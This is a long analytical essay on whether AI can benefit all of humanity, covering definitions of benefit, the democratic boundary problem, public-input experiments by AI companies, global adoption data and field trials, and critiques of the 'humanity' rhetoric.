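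The numbers also depend on a choice about what to count. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that every definition of AGI contains some view of what is worthwhile, and that OpenAI's treats other kinds of work as less valuable. Measuring benefits in the same way would miss most of what a grandmother does when she looks after children for free.

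*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes a material benefit from an opportunity to get one, and both from a right to help govern the technology. A free chatbot gives an opportunity to a student with a phone, but nothing directly to a farmer without internet access. According to the newsletter Savvymonk's summary of Anthropic's interviews with its users, people's hopes for AI also varied by region. Those in richer regions tended to want AI to manage the complexity of their lives, while those in developing regions wanted it to create opportunity.

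### Compared with what, and by when?

Suppose a worker earns 10 today and will earn 12 in 2035, but would have earned 13 that year without advanced AI. The worker gains 2 compared with today but loses 1 compared with a world without advanced AI. If a fair share of the proceeds from AI would have raised the worker's income to 15, the shortfall is 3.

Comparing with today overstates AI's benefits whenever incomes would have risen anyway. Comparing with a world without AI best measures AI's effect, but economists can only estimate the difference because nobody can observe that world. A fair-share baseline depends on a theory of what people are entitled to, so two people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether the worker has benefited.

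Who benefits also depends on when the benefit arrives. A translator who loses work in 2027 may live to take a cancer drug that AI helps to discover in 2040, but a colleague who dies in 2035 will not. Sornette and colleagues recall that the industrial revolutions made some regions prosperous while bringing terrible working conditions and colonial exploitation to others. Later improvements did not help the people who were harmed at the time, even though many people today would not trade places with their ancestors.

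Risk is harder to count. Suppose a company's AI project gives everyone a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 500. The average gain is 4.9, and if all goes well, everyone ends up better off. But the company has exposed eight billion people to a danger they never accepted. Most of us would object to a doctor who tried a risky drug on a patient without asking, even if the patient recovered.

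If exposure to the risk is itself a harm, the project benefits a person only if that person judges that the expected gain makes up for it. The parent of a dying child might accept the odds at once, while someone content with life might refuse them however large the gain. A catastrophe would also spread harm much more evenly than companies now spread the benefits, since it could kill a farmer who had never used AI as well as the investors. The farmer therefore has a reason to want a say in the project as well as a share of the proceeds.

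### Why a vote cannot settle who may vote

Before anyone could ask humanity to choose among these readings and baselines, somebody would have to decide who takes part. A vote on that would need its own list of voters, and so on without end. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, explains that this regress is why a democracy cannot be "democratic all the way down".

In *Who Should Decide*, Valentini lists the three main answers philosophers give to the boundary problem. The first would give a say to everyone a decision affects, the second to everyone it subjects to authority, and the third to everyone who shares national, social or cultural ties. The first of these, the all-affected principle, fits the phrase "all of humanity" best. Warren (2017) explains the intuition behind it in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, writing that people without a say are likely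 to be at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

#### Goodin's argument for including everyone

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) sets out an argument about the all-affected principle that the political philosopher Robert Goodin made in 2007. To apply it to AI, suppose a company can build either a tool for nurses in Kenya or one for programmers in the United States. If only the people actually affected by the decision may vote on it, then whether the nurses or the programmers may vote depends on which tool is chosen, so nobody could draw up the list of voters until the vote was over.

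The natural solution is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. The company could have spent the money on malaria research or on teaching a model Quechua, so the people who would have gained from those projects also have an interest. Goodin accepted that this means giving virtually everyone "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admitted that this was impractical and asked which workable arrangements would come closest to it.

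#### The main objections

Lagerspetz objects that people adopted the principle to decide where to draw boundaries, but under Goodin's version there should ideally be none. It also doesn't identify a second-best option. If the whole world can't vote on a model, it doesn't follow that the United States should decide instead of California. This objection is less damaging for frontier AI than for most subjects, because the worst risks reach everyone. Goodin's ideal at least gives a reason to think a company board is too small a group to accept those risks for everyone else.

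Goodin also thinks it is harmless to include people who have nothing at stake, because they would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people but is open to another million voters. In reality, many of the million would vote on prejudice or trivial interests. If just 50.1% of them voted against the 1,000, they would win even if the 1,000 were unanimous. Random votes would not reliably cancel out either. A million of them would typically produce a margin of around 1,000, and about one time in six they would overturn a unanimous choice by the 1,000. A small community deciding whether a company may train a model on its language would have good reason to keep the rest of humanity out of the vote.

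Miller doubts that having an interest in a decision is enough to give someone a vote on it. Job applicants have a lot at stake in an appointment and can demand fair consideration, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Similarly, a new model may threaten the jobs of a rival company's staff without giving them a right to vote on its release. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* goes further and rejects all five justifications it examines for the principle, including self-government and fairness.

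Miller finds it more plausible that people should have a vote on rules an authority can force them to obey, since the vote gives them some protection from domination. This principle would give most people no vote on frontier AI. OpenAI cannot jail a farmer in Kenya, and American law has little control over the farmer's daily life. Goodin replies, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, that states now claim the right to punish foreigners abroad for crimes such as terrorism and counterfeiting, so even this principle would give many foreigners a vote. Miller answers that a remote possibility of prosecution does not shape a person's life as the laws at home do.

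Miller is probably right that affected people are not always entitled to a vote. But fair consideration is worth little if nobody outside the company can check whether it happened. *Defining the demos* suggests limiting what a group may do to outsiders instead of giving every outsider a vote. For AI, this could mean forbidding a company from imposing serious risks on the public, whatever its shareholders or the people of its home country want. Goodin himself points out in *Global democracy* (2010) that countries widened the vote late in their democratisation. Limits on arbitrary power and ways to hold rulers to account could come first for AI too.

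Miller argues that anyone who sets an electorate's boundaries must also settle which issues it may decide. All of humanity could reasonably claim a say over catastrophic risk, for example, without having to approve a chatbot's sense of humour.

### Who would speak for children, future people and the stateless?

More than a quarter of humanity is under 18. Democracies do not let most of them vote, on the grounds that children may lack the knowledge and judgement to take part. Arrhenius's *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* treats this question of competence as a boundary problem of its own. A world vote on AI under today's rules would leave out the people who will probably live with the result for longest. Adults can represent them, and older children can at least tell those adults their views.

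Future people cannot do even that. Lagerspetz argues that someone appointed to speak for them might improve a decision, but this would not amount to participation, because they could never have authorised that person. Future people also complicate all three readings of the promise:

- AI will influence who meets whom and when they have children, so many people born a century from now would never have existed without it. It is hard to say whether AI has made them better off, because they have no life without AI to compare with. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.
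- If only the total matters, future people could outweigh everyone alive. A gain of 1 for each of 100 billion future people is larger than a loss of 10 for each of today's eight billion.
- If survival is what matters, future people get to exist, but the promise says little about how well they will live.

A Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh may be an adult and still have no say. Myanmar denies most Rohingya citizenship, and Bangladesh's diplomats represent Bangladesh. When governments negotiate the text of the next UN Dialogue in May, none of the negotiators will have the job of speaking for the refugee. Goodin notes that states typically refuse the vote even to permanent foreign residents. Yet an adult refugee is capable of taking part in politics, lives under Bangladeshi law, and would suffer from an AI catastrophe like anyone else. Both the all-affected and the all-subjected principles would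 support giving the refugee a say in some decisions, so excluding refugees is harder to defend than excluding children.

Citizens of countries without free elections do have a state, but it may not speak for them either.

### Does humanity have a single set of interests?

Suppose all these people could take part. Their preferences might still not add up to anything consistent. Here, three people rank what AI developers should put first:

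| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cures | Jobs | Caution |
| Ben | Jobs | Caution | Cures |
| Chidi | Caution | Cures | Jobs |

Ana and Chidi prefer cures to jobs, Ana and Ben prefer jobs to caution, and Ben and Chidi prefer caution to cures. Whatever the group chooses, two of the three would rather have something else.

Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer voting rule would not remove the difficulty. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, into one consistent group ranking. He added two modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too, and the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet all these requirements make one person a dictator, whose preferences always win.

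Sornette and colleagues apply the theorem to the fear that a superintelligent AI might not act in humanity's best interests. They conclude that nobody can define society's best interest coherently and fairly without making someone a dictator, so in their view humanity as a whole has no goal that an AI could serve.

That is more than Arrow proved. The theorem covers rules that use only rankings, which can't show that Ana's preference is mild while Chidi's is a matter of life and death. If we can compare how much different people gain or lose, even roughly, we can use other rules, such as adding up the gains or giving priority to the worst off. Hospitals make comparisons like this when they decide whom to treat first. The theorem also doesn't affect preferences that everyone shares. Ana, Ben and Chidi can all put extinction last while disagreeing about cures and jobs. Arrow's result applies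 to Norway as much as to the world, and nobody concludes from it that Norwegians have no common interest in clean water.

Sornette and colleagues have better evidence from history. Wars, colonialism and environmental destruction show that people have often gained at one another's expense. An AI that raised productivity might greatly enrich the top 0.01% of wealth holders while worsening poverty and pollution elsewhere, and whether that is good depends on whose welfare one considers. The paper also argues that societies have lived with conflicting goals partly because change was slow and many conflicts stayed local. Advanced AI could turn those conflicts into crises faster than institutions can deal with them. This worry is plausible and doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem.

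### Agreement without shared goals

People who disagree about the best future may still agree on what nobody should have to suffer. A Catholic and an atheist, for example, can both oppose torture without agreeing on why it is wrong. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, rather than search for the one true morality.

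Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a limited idea of human rights, centred on basic needs and freedom from persecution. It would rule out using AI to oppress people politically, for example. Even Sornette and colleagues, who reject a universal morality for AI, accept avoiding suffering as a minimum.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the argument from basic needs loses its force once people's needs are met. If 10 was already enough to live on decently, the argument cannot be used to judge whether the change from 100 and 10 to 200 and 11 was fair. Governments' statements at the UN Dialogue in Geneva also showed that not all of them accept the language of human rights.

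Fair procedures can settle some of the remaining disagreements. Two children who both want the bigger slice of cake can agree that one will cut and the other will choose. Similarly, people who want cures quickly and people who want caution might agree, before knowing which side will win, that a company must publish its evidence, hear objections and let an independent body delay a release. Someone would still have to decide whose objections to hear, but this is a milder version of the boundary problem, because hearing too many people does much less harm than giving too many people a vote.

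### What happened when AI companies asked the public?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the results. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's standard principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the model trained on public input as performing equally well or even better.

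The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. Anthropic chose one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, and used it in training Claude 3 in 2024. Abiri (2026) writes in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* that the company's researchers showed that democratic input works and its "product arm ignored the evidence". "Ignored" is slightly too strong, given the principle Anthropic used.

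OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study with a more international sample of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. Researchers then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

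LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI responded to the disagreements by clarifying that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults and more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI adopted neither change. It had a good reason to hesitate over tailored political content, because someone judging a single answer cannot see what millions of such messages might do to an election. But the company decided when to overrule the public, and it did not check its final proposals with the participants.

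OpenAI concedes that its sample was small compared with the world's population, but the way it chose people is a bigger problem. A truly random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whether they come from Belgium or the whole world. OpenAI's participants, however, all had to read English, and Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity, were overrepresented roughly eightfold. OpenAI also picked the prompts. A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released data on the values behind people's rankings, which should help outsiders see why participants disagreed.

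Anthropic has since consulted many more people. Its *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews conducted by an AI interviewer in 159 countries and 70 languages. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* says exactly 80,508 people were interviewed over seven days. All of them used Claude, so the study could not represent people who have no access to AI or have chosen to avoid it.

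A separate survey reported in Anthropic (2026) included non-users, but all 51,993 respondents were Americans aged 16 and over. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government, 20% for international bodies and 43% for independent experts. Asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity's interests, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three choices, and 44% included putting safety ahead of growth. Anthropic's announcement of the results mentions the company's policy proposals on testing and the economy, but no change to its models.

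*Living constitutions* (2026) argues that companies design their models to be deployable everywhere, which in practice leaves them "fully accountable nowhere". It proposes that countries building their own models let citizens help write and revise the models' rules. This would give the rules some democratic authority at home, but not among foreigners who use the models or are harmed by their mistakes.

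The companies' experiments mostly concerned how a chatbot should behave. They did not let the public decide whether to train a more dangerous model, how much risk to accept or how to share the profits, the decisions that matter most to a promise about all of humanity. A company that wanted more than advice from the public could put one of those decisions to people chosen at random from as much of the world as it can reach, and commit in advance to following the result.

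## Who has gained from AI so far, and who has a say?

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI, which produces text or images, between April and June 2026, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). That is roughly a billion people, a large number for products that reached the public in late 2022, but more than four in five working-age people did not use them.

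### Who uses AI?

Microsoft, which sells AI, bases its estimates of AI use on anonymised data from its own software, then adjusts for differences in devices and internet access (*AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2*, 2026). In these estimates, someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
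|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

In the second half of 2025, AI use rose by 1.8 percentage points in the North (broadly, the richer countries) and by 1.0 in the South. Microsoft described this as growth nearly twice as fast in the North, but each group grew by about 8% of its own starting level. To catch up, the South would need a higher percentage growth rate than the North, which it has not had so far.

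Building AI models does not guarantee that people will use them. The United States ranked 21st in the share of people using AI, at 33.0%, far behind the United Arab Emirates (70.1%) and Singapore (64.3%). Bengio and colleagues report that the share is below 10% in many lower-income economies.

The World Bank measures use through website traffic instead, and finds a much wider gap. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with only 0.7% in low-income countries. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which sets out Microsoft's method, objects that counting only internet users overlooks about a third of the world. Including everyone widens the gap further. If 93% of people in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries are online, ChatGPT reached about 23% of all people in high-income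 countries and 0.2% in low-income countries, roughly a hundredfold difference. This calculation is rough because the internet figures are for 2026 and website traffic can miss people who use an app.

Middle-income countries seem to have adopted AI much faster. Steam engines took about 80 years to spread from rich countries to poorer ones, and the internet took about 20, but middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. That early surge may have faded somewhat. By mid-2025 their share was a little over 40%, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). More than half the users of four leading chatbots lived in developing countries in 2025, though those countries have about five-sixths of the world's people.

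People also use AI differently in richer and poorer countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that schoolwork was the most prominent use across countries, especially in poorer ones, and that leisure use rose with national income. If AI helps pupils learn, poorer countries could gain more than their share of users suggests.

### What keeps people out?

About two billion people are offline, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the UN agency for digital technologies. The 6.3 billion people online include 79% of the world's men and 74% of its women, and 82% of city dwellers but 63% of rural people. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* puts the number who lack the basics for using AI at nearly four billion, because it also counts people without electricity or computing.

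People still have to pay for internet access to use a free chatbot. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data package costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the recognised affordability target. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind. Some developers partly get around these barriers by offering advice through text messages or voice calls, which don't need internet access.

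Language is another barrier. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* cites research showing that countries whose languages are common in training data have adopted AI at about twice the rate of others. Those countries also tend to be richer, which could explain much of the difference. But Microsoft found lower use in places such as Malawi and Laos even after adjusting for income and internet access, so language probably matters too. Developers can lower this barrier by making models work better in more languages. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) partly credits better performance in Asian languages for faster adoption in Asia.

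Usage figures do not measure how good the answers are. The safety institutes' joint tests, which covered only ten languages, found somewhat weaker safeguards outside English. In a World Bank survey, more than three-quarters of responding governments in low- and lower-middle-income countries called poor support for local languages an important barrier.

A model can also handle the local language well but work poorly because local conditions differ from those in its training data. One tool for Nigerian health workers recommended too many laboratory tests because it had learned from medical practice in richer countries. Another tool, which screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, rejected more than a fifth of the images that nurses took because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training images.

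### What have field trials found?

The best evidence of benefit comes from experiments that compare people who received an AI tool with similar people who did not. Several such experiments in poorer countries have measured a gain.

| Country and subject | Design and size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana, mathematics | About 1,000 pupils in eleven schools; tutoring by text message, two half-hour sessions a week for eight months | Scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations, at about $5 a pupil |
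| Nigeria, English | Several hundred secondary pupils; six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher | Scores in the ordinary school exam rose by 0.21 standard deviations |
| Kenya, maternal health | 40 health facilities; a chatbot for mothers | Mothers knew more and sought care more often |
| Bangladesh, eye disease | About 1,000 patients with diabetes | Clinics screened 39.5% more patients a day |
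| India, farming | 250 villages; early monsoon forecasts | Some farmers spent up to a third more on their crops, and others saved up to $560 |
| Kenya, small businesses | 640 entrepreneurs; advice through WhatsApp | Only businesses that were already doing well gained |

A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.36 would move a pupil from the middle of a class of 100 to about 64th from the bottom, which is impressive for $5. The World Bank also describes the Ghanaian result as nearly a full year of learning. This is less reliable, because elsewhere in the same report it equates one standard deviation with 4.7 years of learning, which would make the gain 1.7 years.

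Across six trials of AI tutoring in five countries, including richer ones, the average gain was 0.12 standard deviations. The World Bank warns that even this may be too high, because small pilot studies tend to overstate effects. In Türkiye, pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse after losing access to it than pupils who had never had one. A version designed to protect learning largely avoided the problem.

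In health, researchers have mostly shown that AI helps clinics do more. The Bangladeshi trial measured how many patients were screened, but not how many people kept their sight. In a Kenyan trial, a language model that checked clinicians' work improved their record-keeping and choice of drugs, but did not significantly improve patients' outcomes. A review found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care, of which only 17 tested frontline care in poorly resourced settings and measured the effect on patients, services or costs.

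The Kenyan business trial is the most worrying for anyone who hopes AI will narrow inequality. In it, Nicholas Otis and colleagues found no average gain from access to an AI assistant. The stronger businesses did about 15% better with it and the weaker ones about 8% worse, even though all of them had the same tool.

The trials show that a carefully designed tool can help people in poorer countries cheaply, especially when a teacher stays involved. They are much weaker evidence that an ordinary chatbot does so without that support, and most of the billion users have ordinary chatbots.

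### Where does the money go?

The World Bank lists 17 leading publicly traded AI companies. Eleven are based in the United States, two in China, two in South Korea, one in Taiwan and one in the Netherlands. Five of the American companies are due to spend about $775 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. Three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is also in the United States, so most countries rent AI from companies they cannot tax or regulate effectively.

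A company's owners may live outside the country where it has its headquarters. Norwegians gain when Nvidia's shares rise, because their state's oil fund holds some. But a farmer in Malawi is unlikely to own any, directly or through a pension. The usual statistics on AI do not break profits down by the owners' countries.

Poorer countries earn money from AI in other ways. About half of world exports of products for building AI systems come from developing countries, led by China, Mexico and Malaysia. Open-weight models also help, because a local company can download and adapt one without paying to train its own. Developers in Southeast Asia and Latin America have made regional models, some of which can do better in local languages than the largest global models.

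These opportunities may not last. The share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, and the World Bank thinks companies currently sell access to language models below cost to win customers. A clinic that builds its service around a cheap model could face a much larger bill later.

People who label training data have earned wages from AI, but often low ones. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work, so the workers received between 11% and 16% of the price. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then about $1.52 an hour.

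The pay was ordinary by local standards, but the work was unusually distressing. This was one contract from several years ago, and developers now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to judge answers. National labour statistics rarely count labellers separately, so it is hard to say how many there are or what a typical one earns today.

### What can't these figures tell us?

Usage data show that not everyone has access to AI. This matters most if the promise to benefit everyone means that every person must gain, but the data don't measure who gains. A flood warning may save a farmer who has never been online, since Google's AI forecasts are free to 80 countries. A designer in Manila who loses foreign clients to AI and then asks a chatbot for help finding work would count as a user in Microsoft's figures, even if AI has left them worse off.

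Such losses are hard to measure. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies have found no effect on outsourcing or suggested that it could grow. Generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones, so poorer countries may lose fewer jobs as well as gain less. Nobody has added up these losses, along with fraud and higher electricity prices, and compared the total with the gains, so we cannot say whether humanity as a whole is better off.

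The figures also don't measure risk, which people who have never used AI bear too. Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on press reports, which are a poor guide to harm in places with few reporters. Surveys of adoption can't show whether AI has made human survival more or less likely.

### Who has a say?

In September 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven were the OECD and G20 AI principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, and ministerial statements from the G7, the Bletchley summit, the Seoul summit and the Global Partnership on AI.

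The 2024 count of 118 countries left out is now out of date. By the lower of two published figures, 163 countries sent delegations to the UN Dialogue in Geneva this July. Even if all 30 absent UN members were among the 118, at least 88 of the 118 have now attended a major meeting on AI. Some have gone further, such as Tanzania and Togo, which are now founding members of China's WAICO.

Attending a meeting is the weakest form of participation. Speaking is somewhat stronger, but a small state often speaks only through a bloc such as the Group of 77, which has more than a hundred members. A delegation also needs to know what to ask for. By the middle of 2026, more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries with one. A health minister from another low-income country can describe a shortage of doctors, but may have no staff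 who can say which clause of a text on AI would help.

Countries gain more influence by helping to draft agreements, but the gap in who drafts them remains wide. No African state helped to draft the Council of Europe's convention, and Kenya is the only African member of the network of safety institutes. The next UN Dialogue should be more open, because governments will negotiate its text themselves. But large delegations can follow every session and propose wording overnight, while a diplomat from a small mission may have several other negotiations to cover that week.

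Very few countries can block what others do on AI. A government cannot stop a declaration by refusing to sign it. The United States and Britain refused in Paris, and the other countries went ahead. The countries that can obstruct are the five with a Security Council veto and those that control a step in making AI. The Netherlands, for example, can hold up chipmaking because ASML is Dutch, which gives it more leverage than its place in any of these forums.

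Counting memberships therefore exaggerates the influence of many rich countries as well. Italy and Canada belonged to all seven initiatives in 2024, but neither can stop an American company from training a model that puts their people at risk.

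## What do critics say the phrase hides, and what is the reply?

Companies and governments speak for "all of humanity" although most people don't use AI and have no influence over how it develops. Some critics see this only as hypocrisy. Others think the phrase helps keep people out of decisions about AI, because a speaker who claims to represent everyone seems not to need anyone's permission.

### Who would oppose a company that works for humanity?

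The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt made the best-known version of this argument in the 1920s, writing about war. In *The Concept of the Political*, he adapted a saying of the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon: "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat." Schmitt held that politics depends on a distinction between friends and enemies, meaning groups that are prepared to kill each other if necessary. He argued that humanity cannot fight a war because it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet". In his view, a state that claims to fight for humanity is therefore fighting for itself, and has taken over a word that belongs equally to its opponent. This makes the opponent look like an outlaw from the human race, which can make the war more brutal.

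Schmitt had political reasons for the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he thought the victors of the First World War were using international law to brand any violent German attempt to revise the peace as unjust. He sided with the Nazis after 1933, defended Hitler's killing of political opponents, and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. Scholars still dispute whether his earlier ideas can be separated from his Nazi involvement. In *The Challenge of Carl Schmitt*, Mouffe (1999) uses his ideas to warn complacent liberals, and complains that humanitarian rhetoric has displaced political stakes.

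Schmitt's career also suggests a reply to his criticism. He joined the Nazi Party, which spoke for a race and a nation and denied its victims' humanity more completely than any of the states he accused of cheating. Giving up universal language therefore does not prevent the brutality he warned about.

Only a milder version of the argument applies to AI companies, because they don't declare war. Suppose residents of a dry town object to a data centre because of the water it will use. If the company says it is building cures for everyone, the residents seem selfish, and people stop discussing the company's interest in revenue. Governments can do this to each other too. When China's ambassador told the Security Council that AI was a shared asset for all humanity and warned against "digital hegemony", he implied that China's rival was taking something from everyone. He may have been right about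 American chip controls, but appealing to humanity doesn't prove it.

Schmitt also asked who would hold the "frightening power" of a worldwide economic and technical organisation, since he did not believe it would run itself. That is a good question to ask about a company that hopes to build AGI, or about a joint laboratory with a monopoly, whether or not one accepts his theory of enemies.

### Does the language make AGI seem inevitable?

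*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essays differ in style and length (about 1,000 and 10,000 words, respectively), but Barkett finds that both use the same four rhetorical moves, which together present AGI as inevitable and the companies building it as indispensable.

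| Move | Altman's essay | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption: seeming too sensible for prophecy, then prophesying | Admits in one sentence that the story won't be entirely positive, then returns to the "tremendous" upside | Criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts doubled lifespans and an end to most cancer |
| Teleological naturalisation: making AGI the next stage of history | Places an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages | Says AI will speed up a journey to democracy and Enlightenment values that humanity had already begun |
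| Qualified acknowledgement: admitting a problem without changing the conclusion | Accepts that jobs will change, then points out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter | Lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, then predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 |
| Implicit indispensability: making the company necessary without presenting it as a business | Uses a "we" that can mean humanity or the people building AI | Barely mentions Anthropic, and leaves out its revenue and competitors |

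The fourth move matters most for a promise that AI will benefit everyone. Amodei imagines sub-Saharan Africa reaching China's present income per person within a decade. Barkett points out that people in poorer countries appear in these visions as beneficiaries but had no part in writing them.

Barkett acknowledges that two essays cannot show how a whole industry talks, and that the study did not examine whether readers believed them. Some of the readings are also strained. Barkett calls Altman's "deep learning worked" passive, but it is active, though it does leave out the people who chose and paid for the research. Amodei's remark about where humanity was heading is qualified by the words "If not inevitably". The third move is also very easy to find, because a critic can accuse optimists of carelessness if they ignore risks and of explaining risks away if they discuss them. Barkett's test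 is whether an admission narrows the claims that follow it. The limits Amodei admits arguably do so a little, since he settles on roughly a tenfold acceleration, though he leaves a hundredfold one open.

Barkett says that futures in which AI develops at a different pace do not appear in the 2024 texts, but Amodei's later essays do consider one. In September 2026 he proposed slowing down. He still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, so the same companies would still be building AI in his slower future.

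Barkett argues that Altman's and Amodei's visions cannot replace public debate, and suggests a forum where companies have to identify their interests as their own. Barkett does not say that the two men are wrong about AI or should keep quiet. But if they had been speaking in such a forum when they addressed the Security Council in September, they would have been asked first what their companies stood to gain.

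Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Leach presents this as a case of senators sharing the industry's assumptions. The senators may well have shared them, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get the idea from Dally's testimony.

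The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said he did not think a pause in AI development would happen. He also compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, a comparison that supports more enforcement. People can expect development to continue and still want it regulated.

### Does the ideal descend from eugenics?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the ideal of humanity behind AGI. They argue that the push to build AGI has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement, an argument introduced in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping schools of thought, including transhumanism, which seeks to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

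As Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres connect the other schools in the bundle to it through shared ideas and members. They find that these communities are preoccupied with IQ, hold discriminatory attitudes, and have hopes of utopia and fears of apocalypse that resemble a religion's. They also say that billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the movement. In their view, talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps AGI developers avoid answering for harm they have already done.

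Eugenicists also said they were improving humanity. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, supposedly for the good of later generations. Someone who takes "humanity" to mean the species can claim to benefit it while doing terrible things to its members. But if the promise means that every person must gain, a policy that sacrifices some people for the species breaks it. Companies therefore have good reason to say which meaning they intend.

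Critics such as the writer Ozy Brennan object that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a single movement. Some people in this supposed movement want to build AGI quickly, and others think it will probably kill everyone. Gebru and Torres reply that the two groups belong together because both treat AGI as the most important thing in human history. They concede that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views.

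An idea's origins are weak evidence against it. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, and researchers now use correlation to measure racial discrimination. The current attitudes of the thousands of people who build AI would be better evidence, but quotations from prominent figures cannot show how common those attitudes are among them.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it must carry, but nobody can list all the conditions under which a system meant for any task has to work. Government institutes do test general-purpose models for particular dangers, but these tests cannot support a claim that a model is safe for everyone in every use.

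### Do vague promises push aside the question of who gets what?

In 2025 the AI Now Institute called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". A benefit that is large and vague enough can seem to justify any sacrifice. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concerns about AI's effect on the climate by arguing that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, AI has a better chance of solving it, so companies should build more data centres. People who live near those data centres would bear the burdens now, though nobody has said when the benefit would come or who would receive it.

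In the Senate hearings, for example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Even a 1% chance of that is worth $140 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, so almost no present harm could outweigh it. Divided equally, $14 quadrillion would be $1.75 million for every person alive, but the estimate is no evidence that any particular person would receive any of it.

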